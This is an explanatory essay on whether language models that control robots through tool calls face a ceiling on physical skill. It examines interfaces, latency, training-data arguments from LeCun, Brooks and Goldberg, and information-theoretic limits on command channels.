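# Is there a ceiling on what language models with tools can do in the physical world?

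## What the question asks: the system, the tasks and three meanings of "ceiling"

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Current models can also read images and use tools. Software gives the model a list of commands, the model writes one in a fixed format, and the software runs it and returns the result. Engineers call this a tool call. The usual tools are a calculator, a web search or a whole computer, and *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) treats a robot as another tool.

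People disagree about whether a language model with tools could ever match a person's physical skill. The two sides often have different systems, tasks and definitions of a limit in mind, so the evidence is of little use until these are clear.

### How a language model picks up a pair of scissors

Every robot runs a control loop. Sensors measure the body and its surroundings, something selects an action, a controller turns that action into motor commands, the motors move the body, and the sensors measure again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues build their survey of the field around this cycle in *Physical AI* (2026). A loop's update rate is the number of times it repeats each second, measured in hertz (Hz).

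In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose language models to choose a robot's actions. Most of their work used RoboDojo, a simulated test of 42 tasks for a robot with two arms. In one task, the robot has to find a named object, such as a pair of scissors, among several and lift it at least 10 cm.

Each turn starts with three colour images, one from a head camera and one from each wrist. The model also receives, as text, the instruction, the number of simulation steps left, and 14 numbers that describe the two hands. Each hand has three numbers for position in metres, three for orientation in degrees, and one for the gripper, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The model can also read the arms' 12 joint angles but cannot set them. It receives no depth measurements or object coordinates, so it has to judge the distance to the scissors from the images.

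The model answers with one of two calls, `move_eef` or `give_up`. "Eef" is short for end effector, the robot's hand. A `move_eef` call gives new values for any of the 14 numbers, and the rest stay the same. The requested position, orientation and opening of a hand are called an end-effector target. A `give_up` call ends the attempt.

Ordinary, non-learned software does the rest. If the target is out of range or out of reach, the software returns an error and the arm stays still. Otherwise it calculates which joint angles would put the hand there (inverse kinematics), plans a path for the joints and executes it at 25 Hz. A physical arm also has faster, lower-level control loops. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe a joint servo running at up to 1,000 Hz, which converts the difference between the intended and actual positions into torque, and a still faster loop that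 regulates motor current. The language model plays no part in any of these steps. When the motion ends, the model gets new images and a line of text giving the distance between the hand's actual position and the requested one (20 mm, for example), then chooses again. It can make at most 100 calls.

In one recorded episode of this loop, the researchers had reversed the signs of the coordinates without explaining this to the model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The ranges in the tool's description did change sign, which may have been a clue. In its fourth call, the model tried to move the right hand towards the scissors' hinge. The wrist camera then showed the near edge of the table, and the model noted that it had confused forward and back. Its next request was out of reach, so the hand did not move. By the twelfth call it was adjusting only two numbers to bring the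 jaws over the hinge. At the seventeenth it noted that the gripper "has closed against the scissors rather than fully shutting", and tried a lift of a few millimetres. The nineteenth call raised the hand another 11 cm, which completed the task.

Most robotics research instead selects actions with a learned policy, a neural network that has learned from robot data to map observations to movements. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. According to *VIA* (2026), developers usually start from an existing vision-language model and fine-tune it (train it further) on robot data until it produces low-level actions. One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng. Each pass commonly produces a "chunk" of half a second to two seconds of movement, so that the robot can carry out one chunk while the network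 computes the next.

### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

Here, a language model with tools means a general-purpose model that acts only by issuing structured calls to outside software. Naming hand positions is one way to do that. Three others are in common use, and they differ a good deal in where the physical skill comes from.

The model can instruct a learned policy. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), one tool runs a VLA on a short written subgoal, while the other manipulation tools are conventional controllers. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the language model locate the object and bring the gripper to 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point. A policy they trained for exactly such starting positions then makes contact, and the language model checks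 the result. The pair completed 98.4% of trials in randomised scenes of RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, and 69.2% on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. The policy can also propose steps for the model to review. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) tried this on ten RoboDojo tasks, and 85.6% of the executed steps followed the policy's proposal. All of these systems fit the definition, since the language model only issues calls. But much of the dexterity comes from the tool, and Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, point out that such a success is hard to credit to the general model.

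The model can write a controller. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a program that plays a simulated piano with two robot hands, setting 45 joint targets every 0.05 seconds. The model revised its code over repeated attempts. On a scale where 1 means no missed and no wrong notes, it reached 0.902 on a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle" but got no higher than 0.599 on an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne. No language model runs while the music plays, so the model's slowness doesn't matter once the program starts. This is still a language model with tools, in this case a code editor and a simulator, and the model itself wrote the code for every finger movement.

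The model can name the movement targets, as with the scissors. This is direct control, which excludes any learned policy between the language model and the robot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also rule out robot-specific training of the language model. Inverse kinematics is allowed because it is only geometry. Relative commands are allowed too, such as the "move this far and turn this much" format that Zhou and colleagues use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recorded a humanoid that walked to an object and grasped it on GPT-6 Astra's commands, but they did not count it because they could not tell from the recordings what carried out the command "walk". *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) uses "direct control" more broadly, to include models that set motor torques.

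Naming targets and writing code can overlap. Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2024), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, asked GPT-4 for complete hand trajectories and got better ones when the model wrote code to compute the points than when it listed them. For intricate shapes such as a circle or a five-pointed star, success was 60% with code and 10% with a list. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a single tool call may run a program that submits a series of targets. The agents in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) begin with one call per decision and, after a success, compile those decisions into a program that runs without the agent. None of this breaks the rule about learned policies, but a phrase like "the model controlled the robot" doesn't specify whether the model was receiving observations while the robot moved.

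Finally, the model can train a new policy and then use it. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a set of real two-armed robots and let them run the research by reading papers, changing the training code, trying the result and checking the logs. The agents reached 99% success at pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight tries allowed for each success. People had first helped the agents build the software that resets the scene and scores the outcome. The language model remains a language model with tools throughout, acting as an engineer. But when the agents produce a trained network, that network moves the arm, at its own update rate.

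A language model that has been fine-tuned to output robot actions also falls outside the definition. It is now a VLA, because it has learned from robot data and outputs movements instead of tool calls. We would learn a lot about robot data from its success, but very little about what words and tool calls can do. In ENPIRE, by contrast, the language model trains another network and stays unchanged itself.

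### Impossible, levelling off, or too slow

A model's interface is the set of commands it may send and the observations it gets back. For a fixed interface, class of tasks and time limit, S(m) is the success rate of model m, the share of trials in which it completes the whole task. A ceiling is a value that S(m) cannot exceed however good m becomes. The ceiling may change with the interface or the time limit, so the claim "language models can't do this" is incomplete without both.

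In the strongest sense of "ceiling", the task is impossible, so S(m) = 0 for every m. This can happen when the commands cannot express the movement the task needs. `move_eef` moves a hand to a given place, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a task needing continuous contact or fast motion may fail for that reason alone, however well the model understands it.

In a milder sense of "ceiling", better models help for a while, then S(m) levels off at some value below 1. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives a small example. A planning model correctly instructed the policy to pick up a screw, but the policy did not recognise the screw and picked up some other object every time. A better planner restricted to the same kind of command would presumably have had the same problem. The paper proposes a richer set of commands,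 such as "move up and left", which amounts to a new interface.

In the last sense, the task is possible but takes too long or costs too much to be useful. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on a physical robot. It scored 41% with programs it had written in advance and 88% when it chose each command live. A live episode took a median of 12.8 minutes, against 3.8 for a finished program. Much of that time is latency, the delay between an observation and the action based on it. Faster computers can lift this kind of ceiling without any gain in intelligence. But if the task has its own deadline, the delay can make it impossible.

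Balancing on one leg has such a deadline. Berman and colleagues put the rate needed to control legged robots in real time at roughly 83 Hz, but the language models they tested, without extended reasoning, made only 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second. A robot that depended on those decisions would fall before the second one arrived, so the task is impossible at present if the model must control the robot directly in real time. Researchers can remove the deadline by pausing the simulator while the model thinks, but this takes a long time. In the Galbot Team's work, 30 seconds of simulated locomotion took 250 calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours. The model can instead write a controller that runs without waiting for it. Several Claude models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, though that is easier than standing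 on one leg. People don't balance by deliberation either. Zhang and Deng cite a spinal reflex that corrects a limb within about 30 milliseconds.

Threading a needle has no deadline but demands precision, and the worry is that performance will plateau. A model that sees only colour images may not be able to locate the eye of a needle to a fraction of a millimetre, however well it reasons, because the information may not be in the pictures. GPT-6 Astra never completed RoboDojo's tube-insertion task under direct control. That is consistent with a plateau but doesn't prove one, since a weak model would fail in the same way. The closest thing to a success is the pin task in the ENPIRE experiments, where the agents were free to train a policy for the job.

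Folding a towel is more forgiving. Cloth stays roughly where the hand leaves it, and a crooked corner can be straightened on the next move. The closest task tested is folding clothes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 76 points out of 100 on it under direct control in the RoboDojo study, so the task is not impossible, though the score includes credit for partial progress. The Galbot Team got 40 points from the same model on the same task, and 100 when a learned policy assisted. They ran only five trials of each setup, and their harness (the prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits around the model) differed from RoboDojo's. If scores levelled off at 40 or 76, the harness could easily be the reason.

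Clearing a table requires many easy movements and some judgement about what goes where, so time and cost are the obvious candidates for a ceiling. Successful pick-ups in the scissors experiments took around 15 calls, and Berman and colleagues report 15 to 60 seconds per call for Claude models that reason at length. At 15 calls an object and 15 seconds a call, the calls for ten objects would take nearly 40 minutes, not counting the time the robot spends moving. This is only a rough estimate because it combines figures from different models. A robot that slow would be useless in a restaurant but might be fine in a house that is empty during working hours.

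### The two views

One view is that words and tool calls carry too little information per second, and arrive too late, to control skilled movement. Zhang and Deng call it wasteful to write a robot's intermediate thoughts out as text and read them back in. They would have the planning model pass its internal numerical state, which already includes pose, contact and timing, directly to the part that moves the limbs. Isola lists researchers' related doubts about latency and about the models' poor sense of space and weak grasp of cause and effect. On this view, better language models will produce better plans, but robots' hands will stay clumsy until something other than language controls them.

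The other view is that people have announced limits of this kind before and models have passed them. Researchers often assumed that language models could not produce low-level movements at all when Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 30 everyday manipulation tasks. The model handled most of them, using a separate vision system to locate objects. Isola thinks the newer limits are starting to give way too and suspects that latency and unreliability can be overcome, while granting that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems. People who hold this view expect the next models to keep closing the gap, just as earlier ones did things that informed people had said they could not do, or not so soon.

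## Does text contain enough about the physical world to teach physical skill?

The claim that words carry too little information can mean that commands in words can't steer a hand well enough, or that a model trained mostly on text couldn't have learned what a skilled person knows about handling things. If the second claim is right, a faster or richer connection to the robot won't help much, because the model would still lack the skill.

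The training argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical skill depends on fine sensory detail, such as how hard the fingers are pressing and whether an object has begun to slip.
2. People write down very little of this detail.
3. A model trained on text therefore lacks it.
4. More text will not supply it, so larger language models will not become physically skilled.

For a language model with tools, the conclusion also requires a fifth premise, that none of the tools has the missing skill either.

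### LeCun's calculation

The argument's best-known defender is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work behind modern computer vision. He spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and then founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

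His case about data starts with some arithmetic. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he puts the training text of a large language model at about 10^13 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 2 bytes each, that makes 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He compares this with a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, and whose optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second:

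16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 20,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun rounds this to 10^15, or 50 times as much as the text. He concludes that people get most of their knowledge from observing and interacting with the world.

The 20 megabytes is probably too high. LeCun's written version, reproduced in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), assumes a million nerve fibres per eye and 10 bytes (80 bits) a second per fibre. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) measured the rate in guinea pig retinas by showing them video of natural scenes and recording the cells that feed the optic nerve. These cells averaged 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on their type. The whole guinea pig retina came to about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, so it would send roughly 1.1 megabytes a second.

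LeCun has since lowered his estimate to about the same figure. In his latest version, given at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, all the text on the internet and the visual input of a four-year-old each come to about 10^14 bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* and French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. A Chinese news report from November 2026, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, describes a video clip that gives the figures behind these estimates, which are 20 to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each for text and 2 megabytes a second for vision.

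The ratio has fallen from 50 to about 1, but LeCun draws the same conclusion. If the conclusion holds at either ratio, it can't depend on the ratio.

The result also depends on where along the visual pathway one counts. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience review, puts the information landing on the retina at 10^10 bits a second, of which 10^6 leave the eye and only 10^4 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. Here is what each rate gives over 16,000 hours, compared with LeCun's original 2 × 10^13 bytes of text:

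| Where one counts | Rate | Total by age four | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10^10 bits/s | 7 × 10^16 bytes | 3,600 times as much |
| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 20 MB/s | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 58 times as much |
| Optic nerves (LeCun's later figure) | 2 MB/s | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes | 6 times as much |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10^6 bits/s | 7 × 10^12 bytes | about a third |
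| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10^4 bits/s | 7 × 10^10 bytes | less than 1/250 |

Depending on the row, a child has seen thousands of times more data than a language model has read, or hundreds of times less.

Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, and much of what does change is noise. LeCun agrees that video is redundant, but replies that a network needs redundancy to learn by predicting one part of its data from another. That is a good reason to think networks can learn from video, but it doesn't make the number of bytes a good measure of how much they can learn. As for the noise, LeCun points out that no system can predict the texture of a carpet before the camera has reached it, and his models discard such detail on purpose.

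In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the learnable part directly. Their "epiplexity" is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset, excluding whatever stays unpredictable. To estimate it roughly, they trained a network and added up how far its error was above its final level throughout training. Web text had the most structure, followed by chess games and then images. Over 99% of the information in the image collection was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. When they extrapolated to a trillion tokens of each kind of data, text again had the most structure, and video had less than images of the same resolution.

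This weakens any argument based only on the amount of data, but it doesn't show that text has the right content. Finzi and colleagues stress that their measure doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to a given task. A library of novels could score very high on it without containing anything about how tightly to hold an egg.

Training on large amounts of video hasn't produced robots with skilled hands so far either. *Data-hungry World Models* (Chatellier, 2026) notes that V-JEPA 2, a video model of the type LeCun favours, required over a million hours of video. That is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet by LeCun's account no machine can do what a ten-year-old can. Children may learn more efficiently, but they also grab, drop and chew things, and watching can't replace that experience.

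### What people know but do not write down

The argument is stronger when it is about the kind of information text lacks. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement in 1966. He used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or knead dough.

Generalist AI, a robotics company, applied the idea to robots in a January 2026 post on "physical commonsense". The term covers a feel for force, friction and give, which people acquire by acting and sensing what happens. Someone taking a book from a packed shelf may, without thinking, nudge it sideways to make room for their fingers, or slide it to the edge before lifting. According to the post, a model can't learn physical commonsense from the internet, because internet data doesn't include a body that acts and feels the consequences. Generalist trains its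 own models on recordings of physical interaction, so it has a commercial interest in the claim being true.

The example is weak because the company has just written it down. Both people and language models can learn from the post to nudge the book sideways. But the post leaves out how hard to push and how it feels when the neighbouring books start to give. Premise 2 looks right about amounts and timing, but much less so about strategy.

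A skill can also be tacit for the person who has it and explicit for somebody else. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, but engineers can write the equations. A language model may be able to use those equations to write a controller without having anything like a cyclist's feel for balance. The Claude models that wrote balancing programs did something similar, with modest success.

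Touch is a harder case. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory that studies the human hand. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the researchers have numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long to light it. Brooks adds that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

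His main argument is historical. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from data that people already knew how to record and replay, because they had telephones, cameras and writing. But engineers can't yet record what fingertips feel and replay it to another person, so they don't know what a training set for touch should contain.

The match videos are good evidence that touch makes people faster and surer. They are weaker evidence that the task is impossible without it, since the woman did light the match. She is only one person, and she still had her eyesight, the feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, none of which a text-trained model has.

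Brooks was mainly criticising companies that train humanoid robots on video of people at work, and he thinks visual data alone can't be enough. If he is right, LeCun's comparison of reading with seeing leaves out touch, which matters most for learning to use the hands. A model trained on everything a four-year-old has seen could still lack data on how a match feels between two fingers.

### What a model can work out for itself

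A model can infer things that its training text never states, so the step in premise 3 from "nobody wrote it down" to "the model doesn't have it" isn't safe. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the name that comes next when a murder mystery reveals the culprit, a model has to work out who did it from the clues, even though the author may simply have picked the murderer first.

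They also tested the idea on artificial data. They generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another, then hid part of the table from the network. The network learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data did no estimating. In a harder puzzle, the computing power needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. So networks can recover unstated facts, but only if those facts leave traces in the data, and doing so sometimes takes a prohibitive amount of computing power. The shape of a cup affects many sentences about cups, but the exact friction between a particular cup and a particular rubber gripper probably affects none.

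Something like this seems to happen with vision. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that language models trained only on text develop expectations about the visual world, which the study separates into a perceptual part and a reasoning part. These expectations make it easier to turn the models into ones that can see. So text contains more information about how things look than one would guess.

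The models that now control robots also train on images. LeCun has called such additions "hacks", and objects that a model that knows the world through text and image tokens still misses most of what makes the physical world work. He may be right about motion and cause and effect, and images don't record force. But they do fill many of the gaps in what text conveys about shape, position and the usual arrangement of objects, and picking up a pair of scissors depends largely on these.

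A model that has run out of useful text might also learn by practising. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. The physical equivalent is practice in a simulator. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) says that this works well for robots that fly or walk, but badly for robots that handle objects. The rules of a board game are short and exact, whereas contact between a finger and an object depends on microscopic bumps, slight deformations and changing friction, which are very hard to measure or model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

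Practice on a real robot avoids that problem. Generalist's complaint that internet data has no actions or consequences is about training, but a language model with tools gets both once it is running. GPT-6 Astra used them to cope with the reversed coordinates. Pictures that arrive after a movement has ended are good enough for noticing a hand in the wrong place, but they usually come too late to catch a glass starting to slide.

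### Borrowing the skill from a tool

Even if the first four premises are all true, a language model with tools could still succeed by calling a learned policy that has the missing skill. The training argument implies only that somebody has to get the physical data for that policy, and people disagree about how hard that is.

Goldberg argues that robots lack training data, a shortage he calls the "100,000-year data gap". By common conversion rates, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot the same way requires video paired with the robot's motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of in August 2025 amounted to about one year. Companies collect most of this data by having people steer robots by remote control, one attempt at a time. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg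 thinks recovering precise finger movements from two-dimensional images won't be possible for the foreseeable future.

The gap looks smaller now. About ten weeks after Goldberg's editorial came out, Generalist announced GEN-0, and the company profile *Generalist AI* puts the model's training data at over 270,000 hours. That is about 31 years, which would cut the gap from 100,000-fold to roughly 3,000-fold. The comparison is loose, because Generalist gathers data with handheld devices that people use almost like their own hands, while Goldberg was counting data from robots. In a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still saw a massive shortage.

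A robot also may not need as much data as a language model did. The 100,000 years is the amount that happened to work for text and images. GEN-1, the successor that Generalist released in April 2026, averages 99% success on tasks where earlier models managed 64%, and each of those results took one hour of robot data, according to The Robot Report. That hour is in addition to the general training. Still, if each new task takes only an hour of data, developers don't need to collect 100,000 years of it first. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, also fine-tuned a learned policy to attempt the household chores in Benjie Holson's "Robot Olympics."

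Goldberg expects learning from data to win eventually, but rather than wait for the data, he recommends combining learning with "good old-fashioned engineering" for the next few years, meaning geometry, physics and step-by-step algorithms. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, did this with its package-sorting machines, which have sorted over 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data in the process. His list of old-fashioned methods includes inverse kinematics and motion planning, which also carry out a `move_eef` call. A language model that uses them benefits from decades of engineering without having to learn it from robot data.

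Brooks told Communications of the ACM that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." This is more plausible if it means that robots don't learn the hard physical skills from language than if it means that language can't help a robot at all, which seems too strong. When a language model calls a policy that can handle a slipping glass, the policy learned to do that from its own training data.

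### Force, slip and soft materials

The training argument is weakest for tasks where a camera shows nearly everything that matters, such as clearing plates from a table or, perhaps surprisingly, folding a towel. Brooks quotes Holson's explanation that the robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth, only needs to open and close its hand, and can be off by a centimetre or more without harm. GPT-6 Astra's partial success at folding clothes fits this account. Whatever it had learned from text and images was enough to make substantial progress with a soft material.

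The argument is much stronger for tasks where the outcome depends on forces a camera can't see. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, cites opening a jar or a pill container as a task for which language models lack the necessary context. Slip is even harder to handle. Human fingertips contain coiled nerve endings that sense the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slide, before there is much to see. A model with only pictures would often detect the slip only after the object had started to fall.

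The robot's interface may be a bigger obstacle than missing training data. A `move_eef` call has no force parameter, and the model gets no touch readings back, so even a model that knew everything about friction couldn't use that knowledge. If engineers added a slip sensor, a short program could tighten the grip whenever the sensor detected slipping, and a language model could plausibly write that program from textbook knowledge. Brooks himself suspects that people follow a plan while their sense of touch adjusts it. A language model might similarly make the plan and leave the adjustments to the program.

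Kneading dough is probably the best case for the original argument. Bakers write about it, but they mostly describe the result, such as dough that is smooth and springs back when pressed. A model with a camera could check for that result and keep kneading until it appears. But how to push at each moment depends on how the dough resists, and there is no simple rule for this to program and no accurate simulator to practise in. For the general problem, Levine suggests training VLAs. Generalist has people knit and peel potatoes with its handheld devices, so recordings of this sort of skill now exist, but the models trained on them are learned policies.

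## Are words too narrow a channel between planner and robot?

Even if a language model knew everything a skilled person knows about handling objects, the robot would receive only the commands the model sends. If those commands can't carry enough detail to steer a hand, the robot can't use the rest of the model's knowledge, and a better model won't help unless someone also changes the interface. This is the channel argument, and unlike the argument about training data, it rests on exact mathematics.

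### How much fits in a message

The information in a message depends on how many other messages the sender could have sent instead. Picking one of two equally likely options takes 1 bit, one of four takes 2 bits, and one of N takes log2 N bits. A message of n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens is one of V^n possible messages, so it carries at most

log2(V^n) = n log2 V bits

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 16.6 bits. Real text carries much less, because most strings of tokens are nonsense. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts English at about 1 bit per character, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. At that rate, "pick up the scissors" carries about 20 bits.

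The argument also relies on a result called the data processing inequality. Let X be what the model knows, M its message and Y the robot's movement, and let I(X;Y) be the amount of information that Y gives about X. If X can affect Y only through M, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;M) ≤ n log2 V

A controller can interpret, smooth or expand a message, but it can't restore information the model had and left out.

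The `move_eef` call from the scissors task makes a good example. It takes up to 14 numbers, and Zhang and colleagues let each hand's x coordinate vary over a range of 1.6 m. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 values, which pins that coordinate down to about 1.6 mm. For the angles with the widest range, 10 bits gives steps of about a third of a degree. At 10 bits for each number:

14 numbers × 10 bits = 140 bits per call

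A model that makes one call every 10 seconds therefore sends 14 bits a second. A learned policy that outputs the same 14 numbers 25 times a second sends 3,500 bits a second, or 250 times as much.

That gap, the core of the channel argument, is in how often the numbers arrive, not how precise they are. Greater precision takes few extra bits. Each one halves the step size, so 14 bits would specify the same coordinate to a tenth of a millimetre, and giving every number 14 bits would raise the call from 140 bits to only 196. If a language model can't thread a needle, it is unlikely to be because its messages contain too few bits.

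The rate also depends on whether it is measured in simulated or real time. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model sends a position, an orientation and an open-or-close command for each arm, and can hold that target for 1 to 10 steps of a 25 Hz control loop. If it chose a new target at every step, the robot would receive about 3,000 bits per second of simulated time, close to what a fast policy sends. At 10 seconds a call, each simulated second would take about four minutes of real time, but the simulator can pause during each call. If the ceiling came only from bits per second, it should disappear under these conditions.

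### Why the limit on messages is not yet a limit on robots

The data processing inequality limits how much information the robot can get from the model. But a robot whose controller has its own sensors also gets information from the world, much as a driver who hears "turn left after the bridge" steers by looking at the road.

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much a controller of this kind depends on its messages. They adapted a VLA into a planner that writes waypoints (target positions, each with a duration and a gripper command) and a learned executor that turns each waypoint into movement. The executor also received the camera images and the instruction. The researchers then replaced every target position with the robot's current position, so the plan no longer specified where to go. Success on LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of multi-step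 tasks, stayed at 91%. The executor was therefore making almost no use of the targets, even though the channel had room for them.

Retraining the executor to depend more on the waypoints then raised success to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 points. So the messages helped, but the robot still succeeded nearly nine times in ten without knowing the targets. Getting more of the planner's information into the movement doesn't always help, though. A cruder redesign made the executor follow the plan so closely that it largely stopped responding to the camera, and success fell to 15%.

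Most of the 3,500 bits a second are also predictable. A smoothly moving hand will be close to where its last few positions suggest, so new coordinates every 40 milliseconds add little information. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a real two-armed robot swaps two peppers between plates. Their software reduced the 21-second recording from 634 control steps to 45 waypoints. At 10 bits per joint angle, this cuts the stream from roughly 4,300 bits a second to roughly 300.

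But those waypoints describe a movement that had already gone well. A new attempt would also need small corrections whenever a pepper rolled or the gripper landed off centre, and nobody can work these out in advance. Xie and colleagues kept a learned executor between the waypoints for this reason. The channel should therefore be compared with the unpredictable part of the stream, which is much smaller than 3,500 bits a second but contains much of what people mean by skill.

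A message can also be a program. The piano program that GPT-6 Astra wrote sets 45 joint targets every 0.05 seconds, or 9,000 bits a second at 10 bits per target, for as long as the music lasts. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the targets contain no more of the model's knowledge than the program does, and they don't need more. If a program reads a sensor, the robot can also respond to events that happen after the model has finished writing.

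Changing the model but not the channel is also a way to check how much the channel matters. In RoboDojo's `push_T` task, the robot has to push a T-shaped block into place. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60% of trials and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 in none, although both sent the same kind of command through the same software. The channel therefore can't explain GPT-5.5's failures, though it could still explain some of Astra's.

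### How many bits people use

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts measured human movement in bits. In his best-known experiment, people tapped back and forth between two plates while he varied the distance A between them and their width W. He defined the difficulty of each movement as log2(2A/W) bits, so moving 16 cm to a target 1 cm wide is a 5-bit movement. He found that the time a movement took increased linearly with its difficulty. According to Zheng and Meister's survey of human information rates, people reach at most 10 to 12 bits a second in laboratory tasks like this.

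Other activities give similar numbers. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, which is 10 bits a second at 1 bit per character. Markus Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this means the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorise its arrangement, one of about 2^65, and a record holder did so in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

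Speech is a little faster, at about 39 bits a second across the 17 languages that Coupé and colleagues (2019) studied. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that this rate hardly depends on how fast people talk, because faster languages pack fewer bits into each syllable. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts conversational English at only 13 bits a second, because it uses a language model to discount whatever a listener could have guessed from the preceding words.

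By these numbers, a language model that makes one `move_eef` call every 10 seconds sends slightly more information than a person. The model is less skilled than a person, so the comparison is flawed.

Part of the problem is that the 14 bits a second are a capacity, while the human figures count only information that affects the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the human rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. The robot does far worse by that standard. Reaching 40 cm to a scissor handle 2 cm wide takes 5.3 bits by Fitts's formula. Even if each of the six numbers for the hand's position and orientation took that many, the total would be about 32 bits, and one call has room for 70 per hand. A model that knew exactly where the scissors were could put the hand in place with one call and finish the grasp with three or four. GPT-6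 Astra typically took around 15, presumably because it didn't yet know the right coordinates and used the other calls to find the scissors and correct its aim.

The human figures also omit a lot. Zheng and Meister ignore small differences in how hard or how long a typist presses a key, treating them as noise, and they exclude dancing because its information rate would be hard to define. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including these would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the low figure convincing for conscious tasks. Sauerbrei and a colleague later published the objection, and Xie and Alanwar accept it insofar as they apply the 10-bit figure only to language, reading and deliberate choice.

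If Sauerbrei is right, people combine a slow stream of decisions with a much faster stream of unconscious adjustments. A narrow channel is then no obstacle to skill, provided that a fast, capable system below it makes the adjustments. A language model that calls a good learned policy has such a system. A model that controls the robot directly doesn't, because inverse kinematics can't make corrections on its own, so the model has to work out each one and send it as a new message.

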